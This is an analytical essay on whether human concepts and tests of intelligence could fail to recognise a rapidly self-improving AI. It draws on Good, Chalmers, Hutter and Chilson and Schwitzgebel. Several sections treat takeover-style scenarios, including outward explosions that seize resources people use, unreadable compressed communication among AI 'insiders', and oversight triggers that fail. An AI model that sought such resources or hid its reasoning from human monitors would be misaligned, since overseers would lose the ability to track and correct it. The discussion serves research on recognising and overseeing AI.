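# Whether human concepts of intelligence can fail to recognise advanced AI

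## What it would mean to miss an intelligence

People usually judge intelligence by comparison with their own. This works well enough for humans and, with some adjustment, for apes, crows and dogs. Several philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether it would work for artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person. If it did not, the result could be a recognition failure, in which observers do not recognise an intelligent system as intelligent or do not see how capable it is. Such a failure would matter most during a fast takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less, because observers would have little time to discover their mistake.

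In January, an AI system at an imaginary laboratory does the work of a competent software engineer. By May, it is designing training methods for its own successors. The methods work, but none of the staff can explain why. The staff describe these months as a good period for their automated tools, and a government office that monitors the company reports steady progress in the sector. Everyone is attentive and honest. There are at least three explanations for why they missed the system's intelligence, and each calls for a different remedy.

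### Concept, measurement and access

The staff can see everything the system does and still not count it as intelligent, because their concept of intelligence includes conditions the system does not meet. Perhaps they expect an intelligent thing to have a body, or to reason in steps a person could follow. This is a conceptual failure, and more evidence of the same kind will not correct it, since the staff will file it under "search" or "optimisation" as they did the earlier evidence. They might even be right that the system is not intelligent and still miss its importance. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set aside disputes about inner understanding on the grounds that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious.

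In a measurement failure, the concept applies, and the staff would agree that it does if they saw the relevant performance, but their tests do not detect it. Suppose they give the system the same test every month, and it improves enormously between January and May. Its score rises only from 97 to 98 per cent because the test has too few hard questions to show the improvement. A harder test would show it, but someone would first have to suspect that the old one was inadequate.

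The government office has a different problem, which is access failure. The company's internal records contain the evidence, and an official who read them would draw the correct conclusion, but the company has not released them. Disclosure would solve this problem without a new theory of intelligence or a new test.

We can tell these failures apart by asking what would change the observers' minds. If reading the internal records would, they lacked access. If they have the records but would be persuaded by a better test, they had a measurement problem. If neither would change their minds, the disagreement is about the concept. Real cases will often involve more than one failure, because observers without access rely on public tests, and observers whose tests show nothing unusual have no reason to re-examine the concept.

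A dispute from early 2026 gives a milder, real example. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. According to the university's account of their argument, by Erika Johnson, they looked for ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They graded the evidence in three tiers, starting with adequate conversation, followed by expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and doctoral-level problem solving, and finally revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and noted that few humans reach the third.

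Much of their case is against conditions that they think do not belong in the concept of intelligence. They answered the objection that language models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. When addressing the objection that models state falsehoods, they replied that people have false memories and biases too. Belkin added that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent.

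If Chen and colleagues are right, many well-informed people are making a conceptual error about systems they use every day. But their conclusion holds "by reasonable standards", as the philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and so depends heavily on which standard is chosen. A critic who requires an intelligent system to keep learning on the job can accept every test result and reach the opposite verdict. The dispute shows that people can describe the same outputs differently, but it does not prove that anyone has failed to recognise an intelligence. Similarly, Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced disagreement among forecasts of whether AI will transform society more to assumptions about history and technological change, including whether non-biological intelligence is possible at all, than to disagreement about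 the technology itself.

### What people mean by intelligence

Psychologists often take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, or *g*, a common factor they use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers reports that many researchers accept *g* as the core of cognitive ability, while some critics regard it as a statistical artefact. The evidence for *g* comes from correlations among humans, and Chalmers points out that these need not hold in artificial systems.

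In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open how the system works, and could cover a computer or a network of them. It still measures intelligence by comparison with humans in human fields.

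Many AI researchers prefer to define intelligence in terms of goals. The best-known definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, averages an agent's success over all computable environments. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter call the definition non-anthropomorphic because it applies in the same way to humans and machines. By this standard, they ranked every AI system of 2018 below humans because each could achieve goals only within a narrow domain.

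An observer can go wrong with any of these. Someone who relies on *g* may take a machine's weakness at one task as a sign of weakness at others, which is a fair inference about people but not about machines. Someone who uses Bostrom's definition may overlook an ability that belongs to no recognised human field. The goal-achieving definition avoids both mistakes, but an observer who applies it has to know or guess the system's goal, because success at an unknown goal can look like noise.

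### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machine intelligence might rise suddenly goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. His argument is only a few sentences long, and the notion of intelligence changes roles within it.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time, so it needs no single scale of intelligence. The machine is better at chess, proving theorems, diplomacy, and so on.

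Good then observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. The argument now depends on treating intelligence as a quantity. "Better" has to mean "having more of something", and that something has to stay the same from one generation to the next. A machine that was better than its predecessor at laying out chips but not at designing successors would end the series.

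Repeating the step gives a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". A ranking of the machines cannot support that conclusion, because it places the tenth above the ninth without showing how much more intelligent the tenth is or how long the improvement took.

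Chalmers says openly that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare how much of it different systems have. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The crucial premise, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is false, the gains can shrink with each generation. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain in intelligence would be only about 21 per cent.

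The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, objected in an essay for the think tank IEET that intelligence is notoriously hard to define and harder still to measure, and that without a measurement nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++. Chalmers concedes that the choice of measure matters, because if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If each generation doubles the previous one's score, the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On a base-2 logarithmic scale they become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which plots as a straight line. Everitt and colleagues report that the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the same point to argue that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

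The choice of scale matters less for the more extreme forecasts. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that exponential growth is often too slow for the explosion that advocates expect. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The logarithm of such a curve reaches infinity at the same date, so a logarithmic chart would not hide the explosion, but a scale with a ceiling, such as percentage marks in an examination, would.

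Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that drops the word "intelligence". It assumes a capacity, G, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of G. It also assumes that people can create systems with more of G than they have themselves, and that a second capacity, H, which people care about, rises with G. G could be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning. If these premises hold, both G and H will explode unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. This weakens the link between the concept of intelligence and the danger of missing a takeoff. An observer could reject all talk of machine intelligence and still notice an explosion in programming ability, as long as someone was measuring it. But the observer could not assume that every other ability had risen as well, because the correlation between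 G and H is a separate empirical matter.

Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, probably with vast artificial neural circuitry. Machines would then design its successors, and he doubted that anyone could foresee what those would be like: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he was right, intelligence should become harder to recognise as a takeoff continues, because later systems would resemble people less than early ones.

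### Why it matters whether anyone notices

Bostrom later sorted takeoffs by speed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, and the speed determines which responses are feasible. His use of "fast" is narrower than the definition that includes months. The wider definition is more useful for questions of recognition, because an institution that needs a year to agree on what it is seeing will miss a four-month takeoff as well as a four-day one.

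Some preparations do not depend on noticing anything. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that would arrive faster than human institutions can deliberate, and argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, work only if people start on them beforehand. Other preparations depend on a trigger. A company might promise to stop training its models, or a government to take emergency powers, once a certain sign appears. Such a promise works only if someone can detect the sign. A trigger such as "when the system becomes superintelligent" is vulnerable to conceptual failure, and one tied to a particular test score is vulnerable to measurement failure. If a regulator who sees only released products is responsible for the trigger, access failure can stop it from working. Lowering the threshold is not a simple fix, because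 people soon ignore an alarm that sounds for every new model.

How much a delay matters depends heavily on how intelligence grows. Thorstad describes an illustrative model of Bostrom's in which growth is hyperbolic, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and increases a thousandfold in 17.9. An institution that acted at the first doubling would have more than ten months before the thousandfold mark, while one that took another ten months to be sure would have less than two weeks. The model is not evidence that hyperbolic growth will occur. Under the slower growth that Thorstad expects, a ten-month delay would matter little.

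The main positions differ on how likely such a failure is and what would cause it. Thorstad holds that there will probably be no intelligence explosion to miss, because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no single human scale can capture. Some researchers who study basal cognition (sensing, memory, decision and problem-solving in organisms without brains) hold that people have already overlooked agents unlike themselves. Others disagree, arguing that a careful observer can recognise anything that deserves to be called intelligence by what it achieves. Still others reply that one can measure the pace of AI progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Hutter's own definition of intelligence was meant to fit any agent, but he argues that an outside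 human observer whose thinking has not sped up might watch an intelligence explosion without recognising it.

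## An intelligence explosion seen from outside

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes how people could watch an intelligence explosion and fail to recognise it. Hutter was responding to Chalmers, who had argued that intelligence might explode but said little about what that would look like. Hutter imagined two kinds of witness. Insiders are software intelligences that take part in the explosion and live in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster. Outsiders are biological humans whose thinking has not sped up.

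Hutter explained why the computers get faster with an argument from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, in a version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while the researchers think at human speed. Human-level AI systems then take over the research, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the number of doublings grows without limit before the fourth year is over. Hutter expected the laws of physics to stop the process eventually, but he noted that existing computers are so far from the physical limits that a great many doublings could happen first.

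### Inward and outward explosions

In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers. The process ends when the matter has become "computronium", the best computer that can be made from a given amount of matter. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency.

At the start of an inward explosion, outsiders still play a part, as factories build hardware from the insiders' blueprints. People soon become too slow to contribute much. They can still record what the insiders do and study the recordings in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. On the four-year schedule above, the insiders live through two years of their own history between one doubling and the next. An observer who replays the recordings day and night at human speed has a backlog of one year after three calendar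 years. About a day and a half before the four years are up, the insiders have lived through twenty years, and the observer still has sixteen of them to watch.

Eventually, the recording equipment cannot keep up either. Outsiders can then monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as how much heat the process gives off. They might infer from these readings that something extreme is about to happen, but Hutter doubted that anyone would still connect the readings with intelligence. At the end, the process might resemble a black hole watched from a safe distance, and outsiders would take it for "another interesting physical, rather than societal, phenomenon". Their failure is at first one of measurement, but it becomes conceptual when they classify the process by the only readings they have left.

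Hutter considered whether the insiders could prevent this by slowing down and explaining themselves. They could for a while, but a human brain can absorb only so much, however clear the explanation. Connecting the brain to a computer would not help for long, because the artificial part would come to do nearly all the thinking and the person would in effect become an insider.

An outward explosion gives outsiders much less time to puzzle over what they see. They soon have to compete for resources with more intelligent rivals, and Hutter thought their only option would probably be to flee. The expansion could in theory approach the speed of light, so fleeing would not work for long. In both kinds of explosion, he expected outsiders to see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence increase to a certain point, but never to witness the whole process.

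### Why a compressed society could look like noise

Hutter supported this conclusion with an argument from information theory. A society of programs has good reasons to compress its data, because compression saves memory and depends on finding regularities, which are useful to know anyway. But fully compressed data looks like random noise to anyone without the code.

For example, suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth, and that each day's weather is independent of the last. A simple binary code writes sun as 00, cloud as 01, rain as 10 and snow as 11. The sequence sun, sun, cloud, sun, rain, sun, cloud, snow becomes 0000010010000111. In a long message, about 69 per cent of the digits are zeros, so an eavesdropper can tell that they did not come from coin tosses.

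A better code gives common weather a shorter name: 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The same eight days become 00100110010111, which is two digits shorter. Zeros and ones are now equally common, and no digit helps to predict the next. Someone with the codebook can recover the weather exactly, but to anyone else the message looks like a series of coin tosses. This happens with any perfect code, because a better code could use any remaining pattern to shorten the message.

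*The Physical Limits of Communication*, by Lachmann, Newman and Moore, derives a similar result for radio and light. The formulas for information and thermodynamic entropy have the same form, so the electromagnetic transmission that carries the most information for a fixed amount of energy is the one with the highest entropy. Its spectrum is that of black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal warm object, and a receiver who did not know the code could not tell the message from heat. The paper calls this only a thought experiment, since it does not show how to build a transmitter that reaches the limit.

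A computer at the physical limits of computation might not be recognisable as a computer. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer constrained only by physics could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. To use all that memory, it would have to turn its matter into energy. The memory would typically look like a plasma at a billion degrees, or, as Lloyd put it, "a little piece of the Big Bang". In his idealised machine, the memory is in one exact state at every step and looks disordered only to someone who does not know which state that is. An outsider could therefore measure the machine's temperature correctly without recognising that it was computing.

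### Speed without greater intelligence

Hutter distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. Faster computers guarantee a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

Suppose the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and the rest of their virtual world equally. A ten-minute conversation still takes ten minutes by the insiders' clocks, and none of them can tell that anything has changed unless they have a window onto the real world. Through it, they would see the people outside slow down and eventually come to a standstill, but those people would not seem less intelligent. If the extra power instead adds more insiders, the larger society may invent things faster, but no individual in it becomes more intelligent.

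Speeding up only the agent or only the environment does make a difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information but less time to consider it. Hutter suspected that both benefits are limited, because an agent can do only so much with little information or little time. He also asked whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and observed that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

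Slowing down a recording helps outsiders follow faster minds, but not more intelligent ones. If the insiders are human minds running a thousand times faster, outsiders who replay a recording a thousand times more slowly will see something like ordinary human life. If the insiders are also much more intelligent, the slowed recording will be just as hard to understand. Hutter used noughts and crosses to illustrate a ceiling on intelligence. Nobody can play it more intelligently than a perfect player, so perfect players can differ only in speed. If intelligence in general had such a ceiling, and humans were already close to it, outsiders could follow everything in the slowed recordings. Hutter thought it unlikely that humans are that close, but he could not rule it out.

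This led him to ask whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if insiders notice nothing, because their world has sped up with them, and outsiders see only noise. He compared this to the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. His remedy was to define intelligence precisely, as universal intelligence, so that an agent's score does not depend on whether anyone perceives it.

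In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers was more inclined to think that both groups would notice. Insiders would probably have something unaccelerated to compare themselves with, and improved algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. He also described a being that can achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if only speed and numbers had changed, which makes the distinction between speed and algorithms look less important to outsiders. He suggested measuring the two separately and then stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

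This seems right to me for outsiders, because they have to cope with how much happens in a calendar week.

If a government has until tomorrow morning to respond to five years' worth of weapons research, it has the same problem whether the researchers were brilliant or just fast.

### What outsiders could still tell

Outsiders can observe the effects of what the insiders do even when compression makes their messages unreadable. A bank's encrypted messages look like noise to anyone intercepting them, but the money still arrives in the right account. Hutter's insiders send blueprints to factories, which then make better computers. An outsider can test this month's computer against last month's without understanding the blueprints. Similarly, when a computer has checked every step of a proof, people can accept the theorem without being able to follow the proof. Chalmers argued more generally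 that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside. To avoid them, the insiders would have to run their whole hardware industry inside the original lump of matter and export nothing.

The traffic is also unlikely to be perfectly compressed. Lloyd notes that computers need redundancy to correct errors, and a perfect code removes it. A message meant for strangers needs redundancy too. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) explains that an incompressible signal from space looks like fair coin tosses to a receiver without the code, but that a sender can build in redundancy so the receiver interprets it correctly. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a test with the Arecibo message, a simple picture that astronomers broadcast by radio in 1974. Starting with no knowledge of its content, researchers worked out from the signal's complexity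 that it was a two-dimensional image. Insiders could likewise add redundancy if they wanted outsiders to understand them, but they would have less reason to if they wrote only to each other.

A better argument for Hutter's conclusion does not depend on compression. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Data can be highly ordered and still look random to an observer who cannot do the necessary computation. A good pseudorandom number generator, for example, is a short program whose output nobody can predict in practice without its starting value. The insiders' records might look random to people for the same reason, even if the insiders never compressed anything. Outsiders could use powerful computers to help, but Hutter's point about brain implants applies here too. The computers would do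 the understanding, and people would have to trust their reports.

A message that looks like random noise can still be detectable if it makes a signal noisier than expected. In *Listening to the Standard Candles*, Guillochon (2026) searched 77,596 pulsating stars for messages that an alien civilisation might have encoded in the timing of the pulses. He found none, and he acknowledged that his tests for patterns could detect only "designed inefficiency" and would have missed a perfectly compressed message. But a message strong enough for his survey to detect would also have made a quiet star's timing two to five times more irregular than usual. Comparing the star with similar ones would have shown this excess, but he did not make that comparison.

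The same goes for messages disguised as heat. According to *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017), almost no natural object is a perfect black body, and a survey of 789,593 stars found only 17 that looked like one to within about 1 per cent. A perfect black body would therefore be strong evidence of something artificial, unless it was a black hole or a very young star. Lloyd's one-litre computer would be even harder to overlook, because removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Such evidence would show an observer that something needed explaining, which is more than Hutter's comparison with a natural phenomenon suggests, though it would not reveal what the message said or how intelligent the sender was.

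An outward explosion is easier to detect because it takes resources that people are using. Land, electricity and raw materials have owners and prices, and the owners would notice a shortage even without a theory of intelligence. They could still misunderstand its cause. Hutter remarked that bacteria are very good at surviving and multiplying without being very intelligent, so expansion alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

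A purely inward explosion may not be stable. Hutter expected that insiders would compete for computing resources and that those who wanted more would outlast the rest. Unless something confined them, some would presumably look for resources outside. He also described the technological growth of his time as both inward and outward, since people were building faster computers and more of them.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that outsiders would lose their understanding or their land so abruptly. In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared them with foragers living near farmers, and farmers living near industrial cities. Change was faster inside the newer societies, and outsiders found it harder to understand as it sped up, but there was never a sharp boundary beyond which understanding became impossible. Farmers quickly displaced foragers from land suitable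 for farming, but industry has left much of the land to farmers while its output has doubled many times. If AI followed the industrial pattern, outsiders would survive longer, but they would also have less of a shortage to alert them.

Hutter's argument is strongest for the last part of an explosion, and he allowed that outsiders could follow the beginning. In the four-year schedule he borrowed, the insiders are at most eight times as fast as people for the first three years and nine months. If the first doubling took two months instead of two years, the whole process would last four months, and the insiders would stay within the same limit for all but the last week or so. Outsiders would therefore have most of that time to notice the explosion, although the insiders would do most of their work at the very end. A jump in the quality of the insiders' thinking could shorten the early period,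 since the schedule covers only speed.

### Wilczek's hidden intelligences

The physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek has suggested that something like an inward explosion could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), on the website Centauri Dreams, describes his reasoning, from a column in *The Wall Street Journal*. A computer running at 10 gigahertz takes ten billion steps a second, and light travels just over an inch between steps. Parts of a mind that need to exchange up-to-date information at that speed cannot be much further apart, so advanced thinkers who wanted to be both fast and coherent would stay small. Wilczek also thought that the most advanced quantum computers would work best in cold, dark places, far from any star.

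Such a civilisation would "expand inward", a phrase Nicholas Carr quotes from the column in his Rough Type post *AI*, and it might simply want to be left alone. Carr preferred this picture to the usual one of a conquering superintelligence, which he thought assumed that an AI would behave like us. But a wish for solitude is also a human trait. The argument from the speed of light does not depend on that wish, but it limits only the size of a single mind, not the number of minds. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a civilisation consists of many individuals, and that if even one wanted the energy of the stars, the whole civilisation would become visible.

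Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale* points out that the laws of thermodynamics require even the most advanced civilisation to produce waste, which limits how well it can hide, though the amount could be small. Lloyd explains that computation need not give off heat in principle, but that correcting errors does, and that the minimum heat is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. In interstellar space, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, each correction could use a hundredth of the energy it needs at room temperature. A small, cold computer that made few errors would therefore be very hard to detect from another star.

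Centauri Dreams noted that before a civilisation became small and cold, it would presumably have been a biological society like ours, with detectable traces. Astronomers could miss this stage if it was short or happened long ago. People on Earth would be in a much better position, because they would have built the first insiders and would know where the computers were.

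## The view that AI ability does not fit a human scale

In Hutter's account, outsiders lose track of an intelligence explosion because it happens too fast for them to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that people could misjudge an AI system even if it answered slowly and in plain English. They blame the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that one scale can rank all minds from less to more intelligent.

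Their summary on Schwitzgebel's blog illustrates the model by ranking animals by intelligence, from nematodes up through frogs, cats and apes to humans. Writers on AI extend the scale with "narrow AI" below humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence above it. A chess program belongs near the bottom even though it beats everyone at chess, because it can do nothing else. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also relies on such a scale, because it treats intelligence as a quantity.

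### What is wrong with "human-level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it when machines reach it, as they did after machines mastered chess. It also shifts because people improve. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, point out that better tools and textbooks make humans more capable. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

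The standard is vague because nobody knows how to add abilities together. A researcher would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each, and combine the scores into one number for intelligence, such as 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that another, about equally plausible method will always give a very different number. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) finds that the human side of the comparison is vague too. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, so "human-level" does not name a fixed amount of problem-solving ability.

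The objection is that choosing humans as the standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. Humans themselves have small working memories, read slowly and soon forget what they learn. Almost any plan a person makes will fail in the deep sea or in mid-air, and people would rate poorly if they were judged by how well they perform in a dolphin's surroundings.

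Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree, and they do not conclude that it is an illusion. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh success at one against success at another.

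Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, which does supply weights. In universal intelligence, an environment counts for more if a shorter computer program can generate it. The weights therefore depend on the programming language, and the theory does not single out one language as correct. Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence to place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum, though not literally. They accept that real systems may be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

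Weights can also be chosen to suit a purpose. A consumer price index gives bread more weight than saffron because households spend more on bread, and economists find the index useful without believing that it measures the essence of prices. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of "current and future human interest". This is anthropocentric, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say, but an observer who wants to know how an AI system will affect people has a good reason to be anthropocentric. Such an index would, however, miss an ability that nobody has yet thought of as interesting.

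### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), calls today's large language models savant systems, meaning that they have extreme abilities and serious deficits compared with humans. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person on a range of standardised exams, but they also invent facts and tend to agree with what the user already believes. Schneider still counts them as general intelligences, as she does dogs and octopuses, because they combine information from different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations.

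Schneider argues that AI may never pass through what she calls "strict AGI", meaning a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks nobody could distinguish from a normal human's. She disputes the common view that AGI in this sense must come first and that superintelligence will follow soon afterwards. Suppose a typical person scores 50 on each of two abilities, and a savant system scores 90 and 20. Its engineers improve the weaker ability until it reaches 60. The system now beats the typical person at both without ever having resembled that person. To produce strict AGI, the engineers would have had to lower the first score from 90 to 50, which they had no reason to do.

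Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that even if the linear model is correct, a system could reach a human total with a very inhuman mixture of abilities, just as climbers must all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit but can take different paths. They also reject the mountain analogy because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Schneider warns that people who expect strict AGI could miss something "right before our eyes". Her example, the development of language models, is weak because few technologies have attracted more attention. People noticed the models but disagreed about what to call them. Her argument is more worrying for anyone who has postponed a decision. A government that plans to act when AI becomes human-like could watch a savant system improve for years and still not act, because AI may never reach that stage.

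Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence" for ability that combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns unfamiliar in humans. They note that many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the word "savant". "Strange" also makes it explicit that the intelligence is being compared with what someone finds familiar. People find a dog's intelligence more familiar than an octopus's, and both more familiar than a machine's, since dogs and octopuses at least have to find food and mates. A system can also behave in familiar ways but work in strange ones. The Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, covers only behaviour.

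They think it is plausible that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. They give no example of an AI system that people overlooked for this reason, so this part of their argument is a prediction.

### Foolish errors and brilliant results

If an adult mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle, we would worry about their mind in general. Critics of AI have often reasoned about machines in the same way. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no human sees a difference, yet an image classifier that labelled the original correctly will give an absurd answer. Some took this as proof that the classifier had never understood anything and had only learned superficial statistics.

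Drawing on a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue instead that the alteration changes real features of the image, which people cannot see but classifiers respond to consistently. On their account, the classifier reaches mostly the same answers as people by a different method, so it fails on different pictures. Humans also have failures, such as optical illusions, but people do not treat these as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

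This defence applies to a single error or a small group of errors, not to failure across a wide range of tasks, and it does not make the errors harmless. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems with areas of high competence and areas of high error. Such a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users cannot tell where it will fail. In one experiment the paper discusses, AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. How much the errors matter depends on the use. An accountant cannot use software that gets one tax return in ten badly wrong, but a tool that opens only one safe in ten could still be useful to a burglar.

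Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows a broadly human set of abilities. Such tests are informative because of correlations found in humans, which, as Chalmers noted, need not hold in machines.

An AI system's success at tasks that are hard for people does not show that it can do simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs from 2026 that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid motion and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. We would expect a person who had done both to manage much simpler things as well. But *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems and found object permanence and planning actions among the weakest, and language and general knowledge among the strongest.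 Object permanence is the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight, and human infants acquire it early.

But the same study also gives some support to the linear model. The systems' profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. If one system is better than another at nearly everything, a single number can rank the two quite well. There is also statistical evidence for a common factor in AI performance. So a scale could work for comparing AI systems with one another but still mislead when someone marks the human level on it. It could also stop working if engineers built a very different kind of system.

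### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. The computer scientist John McCarthy is credited with saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and not by understanding chess. Recognising speech and reading printed text were also once central problems of AI, and people now think of them as ordinary software.

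By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own standard, Deep Blue's critics were partly right, because success at one task does not show breadth, and Deep Blue had none. People had thought of chess as a test of general intelligence. They learned that it was not, because a machine could play it superbly without being able to do anything else, so changing the test afterwards was not dishonest.

The problem comes from dropping a task as a test of intelligence every time a machine succeeds at it. Suppose an observer lists a hundred tasks that require intelligence and crosses out each one when a machine can do it. The remaining tasks are always ones that machines cannot do, so if the observer judges machines only by the current list, they will never seem to have made any progress, whether they learn one task a year or ten a week. A simple precaution is to keep the original list and count the tasks crossed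 out.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rad Geek People's Daily quotes, thought that the changes in the standard for intelligence looked like "culpable moving of goalposts" when he considered many advances together. But he suspected that the real explanation was that researchers had broken intelligence down into parts that were not themselves intelligent. Rad Geek People's Daily replied that this would make intelligence a complex concept with fuzzy boundaries, not a meaningless one.

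If Alexander is right that intelligence can be made of unintelligent parts, then understanding how a system works is a poor reason to deny that it is intelligent. Individual neurons are not intelligent either, and a complete explanation of the brain would not show that people lack intelligence. The engineers who work most closely on a new system are especially likely to make this mistake, because they know its components best.

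### One year, several rates of growth

Suppose a system scores 100 on one ability and 20 on another, and a year later it scores 400 and 22. Its average has risen from 60 to 211, so it seems to have become about three and a half times as intelligent. But if we think a mind is only as good as its weakest ability, its score has only risen from 20 to 22. Two observers can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system has become much more intelligent or barely changed.

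Many possibilities lie between these two. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, penalises imbalance moderately. The harmonic mean penalises it more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied these formulas to two real systems. It used scores from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which rated language models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence.

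| How the scores are combined | Invented system, after one year | GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 to 211 | 27 to 58 |
| Geometric mean | 45 to 94 | 0 to 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 33 to 42 | 0 to 0 |
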